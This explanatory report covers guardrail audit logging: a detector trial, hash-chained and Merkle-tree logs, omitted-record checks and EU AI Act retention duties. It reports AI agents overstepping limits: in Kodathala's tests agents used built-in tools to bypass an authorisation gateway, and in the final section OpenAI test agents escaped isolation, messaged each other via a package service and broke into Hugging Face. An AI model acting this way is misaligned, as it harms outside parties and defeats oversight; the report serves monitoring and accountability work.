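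Under the pre-registered rules, the observer could leave shadow mode if no recurring false alarm remained unfixed, days without alarms cost almost nothing, and the observer had either caught a real failure or raised no alarms. The last condition allowed an observer that had never caught a failure to qualify.

On the first day, 29 June 2026, a rule against repeated filler text misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. Wu fixed the rule that day; otherwise the false alarm would have recurred daily. The registered trial then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, with no alarms. Wu then switched the observer to its enforcing mode, in which its verdicts affect quality scores and can alert a person. The next 12 recorded days also produced no alarms. Wu reports the precision for those days as undefined, because there were no flags to divide by.

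Wu dates the rules for analysing the enforcing period to 31 July, six days after the switch, although the paper's summary says they were set before the period began. The rules are therefore weaker protection than the summary suggests, though Wu says nobody had read the period's data by then.

The trial is reasonable evidence that the repaired observer rarely raises false alarms on this one system. It provides little evidence about misses, because a detector that can't find anything would also have been silent for 26 days. Wu acknowledges this limitation, and other results in the paper make it a serious possibility that the observer was silent because it couldn't detect failures. In an offline test, the fixed rules caught all six past failures they were designed for but none of four unfamiliar ones, such as a made-up conference acceptance. The judge might have done better, but it never read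 a report during the 26 days because no rule fired.

The observer also couldn't detect failures that left no text for it to read, such as a process dying silently, and 16 of 24 earlier incidents in the system had left none. In September, Wu found that when a source ran several times a day, the observer had been reading only that day's last section.

An incident after the trial shows that the system could make mistakes without triggering an alarm. On 18 August, a person reading a routine nightly report noticed that the system had invented a credibility label and overrated a social-media source. None of the five rules could detect either mistake. The observer was in enforcing mode, and its history contains no alarms between the end of the study and 5 October.

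Even the figure of 26 silent days depends on which alarms Wu counted. On 6 and 9 July, a different check in the same daily job wrongly reported that a working mechanism had failed. Wu lists both false alarms among the observer's own faults, but the registered count apparently covers only alarms about errors disguised as plausible text.

The observer's settings could also be misleading. Before the switch, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode after someone turned enforcement on. On the first enforcing day, the reports listed the observer's verdicts as affecting the quality scores, but the program had added them too late to have any effect. A log therefore needs to record the mode the operator selected, the mode in which the detector actually ran, and the action that followed.

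An operator can learn more from silent days by planting known failures in the live system, like the test attacks in the Prisma example. Wu tested each rule offline by disabling it and confirming that an old failure then went undetected. That test shows that the rule matters, but not that the live observer reads the whole report. A failure planted in the first of a source's two daily sections would have exposed the defect that Wu found only in September. To find unfamiliar failures, people still have to read a random sample of the reports that raised no alarm. A later section explains how large the sample must be.

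## Hash-chained audit trails: making changes to the log detectable

Replaying old scores against a new threshold gives the wrong answer if someone has edited the log, and a database like DefenseClaw's offers little protection against edits. Developers often call a protected log *append-only*, meaning people can add records but not change them. The term covers three protections of very different strength.

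### Three meanings of "append-only"

In the weakest version, application code blocks changes to records. Padosoft's *laravel-ai-guardrails*, a package of safety checks for applications built with the web framework Laravel, raises an error if any part of the application tries to update or delete an audit row through the usual interface. Its *Append-only audit* documentation says the developers preferred this to a rule inside the database because it works with every kind of database, but acknowledges that an operator with direct database access can still change the rows. It also lists the block under "tamper-evidence". This label overstates the protection, because the documentation describes nothing that would reveal such a change afterwards.

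European privacy law can require a company to erase personal data, so the package deliberately includes a purge command that bypasses the refusal. As laravel-ai-guardrails' *Audit hygiene & GDPR retention* explains, the command either blanks the prompt and the user's identity in old rows or deletes the rows. It won't run without the name of a responsible person or program, and it logs that name, the cutoff date and the number of rows affected. An auditor can therefore learn, for example, that a nightly job removed 4,000 rows, but not what the rows contained.

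Write-once storage gives stronger protection than blocking changes in the application. It rejects changes from every program until a retention period ends, so a bug or an intruder in the application can't rewrite old records. The protection depends on how well the people who administer the storage are separated from the people who might want to change the log.

The remaining version makes alterations detectable, usually with a *hash chain*, but does not prevent them. An operator can combine it with either of the others.

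### Three records in a chain

A hash chain uses the same kind of fingerprint as DefenseClaw's placeholders, but each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. The version in Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, a paper on a gateway that authorises AI agents' tool calls, is:

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ i ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the content of record i, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous record's hash, and ‖ means joining the parts end to end. For the first record, h<sub>i−1</sub> is a fixed starting value. Every program must also write the same record in exactly the same way. If one program writes a score as 0.8 and another as 0.80, the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the record.

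Suppose a bug caused the application in the earlier example to let the hostile web page through even though the judge flagged it. The log contains these three records. The hashes are invented and shortened to four digits.

| i | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | classifier: 0.62, passed | `0000` | `4be1` |
| 2 | judge: flagged | `4be1` | `9c07` |
| 3 | action: allow | `9c07` | `e25a` |

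An employee who wants to hide the bug changes record 2 to "judge: passed", so that the incident looks like an ordinary missed attack. What an auditor finds depends on how much of the table the employee also rewrites:

| What the employee rewrites | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the text of record 2 | valid | own hash is wrong | still matches the stored `9c07` |
| also the hash of record 2, now `71d3` | valid | valid | previous hash is wrong |
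| also both hashes in record 3, now `71d3` and `5f90` | valid | valid | valid |

In the first row, an auditor's program that ignores the stored hashes and recalculates the whole chain from the start would report record 3 as well. In the last row, it would report nothing. SHA-256 is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole table can produce a valid chain that contains a false record.

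Deleting the end of the log is easier still. *BioFirewall*, a 2026 paper on screening AI-designed genomes, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. If the employee deletes record 3, the first two still verify, and the log looks as if it had always been shorter. Auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states, but only if they already know the last hash or the number of records.

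*BioFirewall* (2026) supports including a secret key in each hash in the chain. An intruder who can write to the log can't recalculate the hashes without the key, but the operator still can.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outside party

The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the record count to somebody the operator doesn't control. If an outside party holds `e25a` and the count 3, neither the rewritten chain ending in `5f90` nor the shortened one will match. The outside party learns nothing about the prompts, because it receives only the hash and the count. Without this step, a log may be tamper-evident, but the operator remains part of the "trust model" (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

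In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested hash chaining on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. They edited or deleted events at ten positions without repairing the later hashes, and a plain chain revealed the change at nine. It missed the change to the final event because their design stores an event's hash only in the next event. They also built ten alternative histories in which every hash was correct. The plain chain detected none of these, while comparison with hashes stored outside the log detected all ten. A plain chain's success against simple edits is therefore weak evidence that it would detect tampering by an attacker who recalculates the hashes.

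The outside party can be a timestamping service, which signs the hash and the time together, or a *transparency log*, a public append-only list that anyone can inspect. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the hash on a public blockchain instead. They argue that this is worthwhile when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. If the organisations did agree on one, they say, a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough. They didn't test these alternatives against their own system.

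Lodging a hash protects only the records that came before it. If the operator lodges one every midnight and an intruder takes over the machine at 2 p.m., the intruder can rewrite the last 14 hours without detection. More frequent lodging shortens this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 events arriving at one per second:

| Events between lodgings | Longest window | Number of lodgings | Cost on main Ethereum network | Cost on a cheaper secondary network |
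|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

These are projections from transactions on a test network and assumed fees, so the ratios are more informative than the dollar amounts. The window also grows if the outside service is unavailable or the operator delays, so someone has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule.

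A lodged hash shows that the log changed, but recovering the original record requires a copy on another machine. Once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, the program may write false records, and lodging their hashes only makes later changes to those records detectable.

### Proving one record without showing the others

A customer who disputes a refusal may want proof that the company's record of it is in the log. With a plain chain, the customer would need every later record up to the lodged hash to check this, and those records concern other people.

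A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash, the *root*, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies the record along with d and H(a ‖ b). The customer hashes the record to get c, hashes c together with d, hashes H(a ‖ b) together with the result, and compares the answer with the lodged root. The proof for a log of four records needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records needs about 20, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

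Agent Flight Recorder builds a separate tree for each batch of events, normally 100, so a proof within a batch needs seven hashes. It chains the batches by hashing each new root with the previous batch's result. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer matches the batch now before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues credit these methods to earlier work. Schneier and Kelsey showed in 1999 how to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over a machine, and Crosby and Wallach described efficient tree-based proofs for logs in 2009. In 2013, Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified Certificate Transparency, which applied Merkle trees to public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The 2026 designs apply the same methods to AI systems.

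### What the 2026 designs record and cost

Ojewale and colleagues' prototype is a small Python library that writes events to a text file, one per line. It covers a model's whole life cycle, including training, deployment, human approvals and individual requests. Their wider design includes an event called `GuardrailTriggered`. Judging by its name, it would not record checks that found nothing, so an operator would need to add an event for those.

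Kodathala's gateway records every decision to allow or deny a tool call, with a reason such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`. It runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so an attacker who controls the agent can't edit the log directly. Agent Flight Recorder keeps the broadest record of a single action: what the model proposed, which guardrails evaluated it and under which policy version, who approved it, what ran and what changed.

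| | Audit trail library | aiAuthZ | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | hash chain | hash chain | hash chain and Merkle trees |
| Outside lodging | suggested, not in the prototype | left to the operator | public blockchain |
| Reported delay | none | 0.006–0.030 ms per decision | 0.048 ms per event (median) |
| Reported storage | none | none | 512 bytes per event |

The two delays aren't comparable because Kodathala's figure is for the whole authorisation decision, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for the chain. The paper describes the decision in one place as including two encrypted database writes. Six thousandths of a millisecond is very short for that, so the figure probably leaves out the time needed to store the record safely.

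Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 0.027 ms and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which took 0.020 ms and 272 bytes in the same test. The 0.048 ms and 512 bytes that they say it "adds" are totals. A million events would take up 512 MB instead of 272 MB. About one event in a hundred took 30 ms, because the program has to sign a blockchain transaction when it closes a batch; the researchers suggest doing the submission in the background. The typical delay is negligible even compared with the 3.4 ms per request taken by the fast word-counting classifier from the first section.

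In the same tests, a text search of the plain log for one guardrail decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured records by field returned only the relevant one. This benefit has little to do with hashes, and an ordinary database with the same fields could presumably do as well.

### A ledger under load

None of those measurements establishes whether records survive when several programs write at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested this on the decision log, or ledger, of a system that checks agents' actions. When the checks ran one after another, every expected record was there. With simultaneous writers, records disappeared:

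| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

With the fix, a lock lets only one program write at a time, each record goes to the file in a single write, and the program waits until the operating system has put the record on disk. Jing repeated the test five times at each level without losing a record, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The losses before the fix are specific to this program, but the mistake is easy to make with any shared text file, including the format Ojewale and colleagues use.

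A hash chain can also fail when two programs write to it at the same time. If both read the hash of record 500 and each writes a record 501, the chain splits, and an auditor may mistake the split for tampering. Agent Flight Recorder therefore sends every event through a single writer.

Jing also found that the program silently skipped damaged lines when it read the ledger, so nobody learns of them unless a separate check counts them. Reading also became slow. Finding the newest record among 50,000 took 164 ms until Jing made the program search backwards from the end of the file, which cut the time to 0.83 ms. Finding the oldest still took 228 ms. A full check of a hash chain has to read every record, so operators of large logs may prefer to check each new batch of records against the last lodged hash.

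### Erasing content without breaking the chain

If a record's hash covers the text of a prompt, erasing the prompt breaks the chain. The purge command in the Laravel package would cause exactly this problem if its table had one. Kodathala avoids it by hashing the content separately and including only that hash, the *digest*, in the chained record:

digest = SHA-256(content)

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ i ‖ decision, digest and other fields)

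The content itself is stored encrypted in another column. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears that column, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The decision and the digest remain, so an auditor can recalculate h<sub>i</sub> and get the same value as before.

Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying an encryption key so that nobody can read the data. aiAuthZ keeps its key and clears the encrypted text instead. An old backup of the database would therefore still contain the encrypted text, and anyone with the gateway's master key could decrypt it.

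Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, relies on destroying keys to erase events. A master secret generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates a key for each event. In a batch of 100 events, an operator can give an auditor the keys to three without revealing the other 97. But deleting one event's key erases nothing, because the batch key can generate it again. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key and make sure nobody can regenerate it from the master secret. Destroying the batch key makes every event in the batch unreadable, even if only one customer asked for erasure, unless the operator first re-encrypts the others.

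The digest stays either way, so someone could still guess a short or predictable text from it, as with DefenseClaw's hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies European privacy law. They say compliance depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

### Checks that left no record

A valid chain whose latest hash is stored outside the system shows that nobody has changed the records since that hash was stored. It doesn't show that a verdict was right. If the classifier scores a hostile page at 0.62 and passes it, the chain preserves that mistake. The chain also doesn't show that the application recorded every check, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude such completeness from their system's goals.

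*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limit. To apply the proof to a guardrail, suppose an application handled 1,000 requests, checked them all and recorded every check. If it had instead handled 1,001 requests, let the last one through unchecked and recorded nothing about it, the log would be identical, including its hashes, signatures and lodged values. An auditor can't tell from the log alone which of the two happened, so the log can't establish that the application checked every request.

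In Kodathala's tests, when two agent programs kept their built-in tools for files, web access and system commands, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's hash chain would have been valid even though it had no row for the action. Kodathala's strongest countermeasure is to keep passwords and access keys on the gateway, so that tools that bypass the gateway can't use them.

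Finding an omission requires a second record, written by something the audited program doesn't control. *Hearsay* (2026) describes such a record for a *harness*, the software that runs an agent. A separate process logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and a program then compares this outside log with the harness's own. Entries found only in the outside log are omissions, and entries found only in the harness's log are inventions or rewrites. Zhao reports that in a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of them, while comparison with the outside log flagged all 28.

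The outside log has the same limit, because it can prove that the agent produced a statement but not that the statement is accurate. In *Hearsay*, most of what examiners quoted from this log was the agent's own words.

### Sequence numbers and matching counts

Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions with less overhead. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring multi-agent systems, puts recorders at five points, including model and tool calls, and each recorder numbers its entries. An auditor who receives entries 501, 502 and 504 can tell that entry 503 is missing.

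If the application assigns the number only when it writes the log row, a check that was never logged leaves no gap in the sequence, so the numbering reveals deleted rows but not omitted ones. The application should instead assign the number when it sends content to the detector. Even then, a request that never reaches that point leaves no gap, so the operator also needs a count of requests from another source.

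A web gateway or load balancer run by another team can supply that count. If every detector writes one row per request, with one of the four outcomes from the first section, its rows should add up to the number of requests. Suppose the gateway counted 10,000 requests in a day:

| Detector | Passed | Flagged | Skipped | Failed | Total | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | 9,850 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
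| Classifier | 9,610 | 200 | 150 | 0 | 9,960 | 40 |
| Judge | 700 | 90 | 9,190 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |

The classifier skipped the 150 requests that the pattern rule had already flagged. The judge should have skipped those 150, the 200 that the classifier flagged and the 8,800 that scored too low to need a second opinion. That makes 9,150 requests, but the log records 9,190 judge skips. The extra 40 are probably the requests with no classifier row. Perhaps the classifier crashed without recording a failure, and the guardrail treated the missing score as a low one. If so, 40 requests reached the model after only a pattern check. A hash chain over all 29,960 rows would still be valid even though those 40 classifier rows are missing.

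The operator should match request identifiers as well as totals, because errors can cancel out. If the classifier had also written 40 duplicate rows after retries, its total would have been exactly 10,000. If another company runs the detector, the vendor's scan log can serve as the second record, provided the application has stored the vendor's scan identifiers.

A mismatch still needs an explanation. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed and chained log is valid and contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the case undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Similarly, the classifier may never have checked the 40 requests, or it may have checked them and lost the rows,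 much as a tracing system drops spans. The classifier's server might have its own count of the texts it processed that day. If that count is 9,810, the same as the number it passed or flagged, the 40 requests probably never got a score.

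## The EU AI Act: what high-risk systems must log and for how long

Whether 40 missing classifier rows break the law depends on what the application is for. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log, and Article 19 requires the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet.

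### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is part of a regulated product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system in one of these fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, but its provider must document that assessment. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. An ordinary support chatbot or coding assistant would probably not be high-risk under either annex.

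The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates in an amended Article 113:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
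| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The logging duties themselves have not changed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, contains no amendments to Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Some older systems may never have to comply. The Act applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and left unchanged could therefore be exempt from the logging duties. It is unclear whether replacing one of its detectors would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

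The Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, for products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection. Machinery has moved out of the full high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the Commission must write equivalent duties, including those in Article 19, into the machinery rules.

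The Omnibus also gives providers of ordinary systems a reason to keep guardrail records. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A system built for other purposes falls under the ban only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The law's preamble lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The ban doesn't require logging, but a provider without filter records would find it hard to show that its safeguards meet this standard.

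### What the three articles require

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may come to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
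- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

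For every other high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't list specific log contents. It doesn't require a hash chain or a separate record for each detector, and it doesn't mention scores, thresholds or correlation identifiers, though a company may have good reasons to use them.

Article 12 also requires only that the system be able to log events, so a deployer might switch logging off, or lose the records through a configuration mistake like the missing `TracerProvider` in NeMo. Article 26(6) wouldn't help, because it covers only logs that the system generated. But the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and use them to monitor the system. A provider can therefore prevent much of this problem by including logging in the instructions.

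Providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* contains the rule for providers. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

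Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and neither article defines control. A deployer that runs the whole system on its own machines, with a local database like DefenseClaw's, would presumably control the logs. If the provider hosts the system and the deployer sees only a dashboard, the provider would have most of the control. The provider and deployer may both have to keep logs if each holds a copy.

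Suppose a recruitment system sends text to Prisma AIRS, a third-party detector, and its vendor, Palo Alto Networks, holds the scan log. Palo Alto Networks is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system, so Articles 19 and 26(6) wouldn't oblige it to keep the log. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of tools or services used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover access to scan logs and how long the supplier keeps them. The rule exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but an operator who runs such a tool usually holds the logs anyway.

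Six months is longer than many logs last by default. DefenseClaw's local event file, for example, lasts 30 days at most. The obstacle is the default setting rather than the cost of storage, since six months of stage results would take up about 11 GB before compression at the earlier example's 20,000 requests a day.

Six months may also be too short. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises certain systems, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and can penalise an infringement up to five years later. The Office can order a company to retain data needed for an assessment, but a company that deletes its logs after six months may no longer have them when the order arrives.

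### The blocked request under Article 12

The assistant in the first section, which blocked a hostile web page, is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act requires none of its five log rows. Suppose instead that an employer uses a high-risk version to assess job applicants, that the page is an applicant's online portfolio, and that the provider built the detectors into the system. Article 12 doesn't settle which rows the system must be able to record, so the answers below are interpretation:

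| Record | Plausibly required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| final verdict: flagged, block | yes | an attack that could have exposed personal data reached the system |
| judge: flagged | probably | it explains the block |
| classifier: 0.62, passed | arguable | the provider could use this miss to monitor the classifier |
| pattern rule: passed | weak case | it is a routine result |
| output check: skipped | weakest case | there was no reply to check |
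| text of the page | not expressly | Article 12 specifies input data only for biometric identification |

On a narrow reading of the Act, a single row recording the block, its time and its reason would be enough, because it captures the event that matters for risk. The argument for a broader reading is that it supports monitoring, since a provider with only the final verdicts would find it harder to notice that one detector had deteriorated. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* takes the broad view and recommends logging the model's individual runs, which would help the provider identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and notice when the system's performance drifts.

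The broader reading is more convincing for the classifier's miss than for the skipped output check. Even if the provider needs results from each detector, it could store them as five rows or five fields in one row.

Detailed records would be more important if a bug had let the page through after the judge flagged it. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. A log with only the final action, "allow", would not show the deployer that anything had gone wrong.

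### The logging standards

Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, covers common capabilities and requirements for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The year in the number doesn't confirm that the international edition has been published.

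The consultation draft in *Artificial intelligence* (European Committee for Standardization, 2025) lists the kinds of event that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes. The blocked page would fit at least two of these categories. The draft also has sections on traceability, outside parties' access to logs and monitoring the logging component for anomalies. Such monitoring could help an operator notice missing classifier rows. The final wording may differ.

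A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, applies this material to the Act. The May draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen. A classifier's failure to run could therefore be an event worth logging. The draft also interprets "traceability" in Article 12 to mean that an authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For a guardrail, this favours recording the detector and policy versions.

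The draft would also require longer retention if a hazard could cause irreversible harm. The logs would have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects people, this might take longer than six months, since a pattern of discrimination can take years to emerge.

Neither European text is binding. CEN plans to publish them in May and June 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. A system that complies with a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act only after the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal. Until then, providers can use the drafts only as a guide.

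### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

A prompt can contain names, health details or a whole job application. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for the purpose of the processing. People can also demand that their data be erased on several grounds, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. An investigator would prefer to keep every prompt as evidence, but these rules may not allow it.

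An organisation can refuse a request to erase data from a guardrail log to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The other exceptions to the right to erasure, such as those for free expression, public health and archiving, will rarely apply.

The AI Act and the GDPR each partly defer to the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Omnibus confirms that the Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected. But the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, and the six-month minimum is one. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This is a sensible reading for records that Article 12 requires, since people could otherwise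 have them deleted on request, but it is a weaker argument for keeping text that Article 12 doesn't require.

Suppose the recruitment system blocks the applicant's page on 1 March 2028, and on 1 May the applicant asks the employer to erase everything. On this reading, the outcome would depend on the record:

| Record | On 1 May | After 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| verdict and judge's flag, if Article 12 requires them | keep | erase, unless the system's purpose justifies a longer period or a legal claim needs them |
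| text of the page, kept by choice | erase, unless the employer can show a continuing need | the same |

An unfinished investigation of the attack might count as a continuing need. If the applicant has also complained that the system rejected them unfairly, the exception for legal claims could cover the text and the verdict until the dispute ends. It would be much harder to justify keeping every applicant's text in case one of them sues.

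The employer also has to show that it needs to keep the data in the form it does. If a rule name, a time and a verdict are enough to monitor the system, it is hard to justify keeping the full prompt as well. Metadata-only records like Docker's therefore ease the conflict.

An operator that stores the text separately from the decision can keep the decision row for at least six months and delete the text sooner, unless the text is under a documented hold for an investigation or a claim. A hash-chained log allows this if the chain covers only a digest of the text, as in Kodathala's design. But if the digest or the other fields can still be linked to the applicant, they may be personal data, and the operator needs a legal reason to keep them too.

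## The 2026 agent incidents: reconstructing events from logs

How long an operator needs to keep its logs depends partly on how long an incident can go unnoticed. In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked people and companies outside the test in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Investigators had to work out from logs what the agents had done. At OpenAI, some alarms had gone off weeks earlier, and staff saw them and let the test continue.

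### From the first alert to attribution

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Instead, they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates:

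| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| around 26 May | an OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool reports network scanning; responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the test run |
| 5 July | after an outage, responders find that agents have compromised the package service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
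| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual activity by internal accounts; responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports |

The June alert was correct, but the test was allowed to continue, which the first section's log would record as "flagged, allow". Responders also noticed the message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. The report doesn't say whether the responders on 5 July had seen the earlier findings. An incident identifier copied into all three records and a row giving the reason for letting the test run would each have made the connection easier to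 see.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI tested this monitoring on an incident it already knew about, and the report gives no false alarm rate for it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker moved through the company's systems over a weekend. The alarm came when a language model that sorts through security telemetry connected several signals, but the disclosure doesn't say when the first one appeared. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response was slower that weekend.

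Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process logs full of real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. The timeline showed what the attacker had done, but on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

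### How the two investigations met

The two companies' logs had no common correlation identifier. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

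The matching credentials alone were weak evidence because two attackers can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that the match made a common cause possible. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found OpenAI's hostname and the same outside storage account. Together, these values served as an unplanned correlation identifier.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its own data. The report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it by 17 July, the two companies could have connected the cases three days earlier by comparing technical details. Companies can compare such details without revealing live credentials by exchanging full hashes, because long random credentials are practically impossible to guess.

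### Counting agents and messages

Three people conducted the outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

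The reviewers' two main records were a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covered one agent's run, including its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes as it works.

Agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry on the board. About 87% of the entries were pieces of 5,855 files. After reassembling them, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and estimated that the unclassified entries contained a few thousand more, for a total of more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting each entry as a message would have given a total about 17 times as high.

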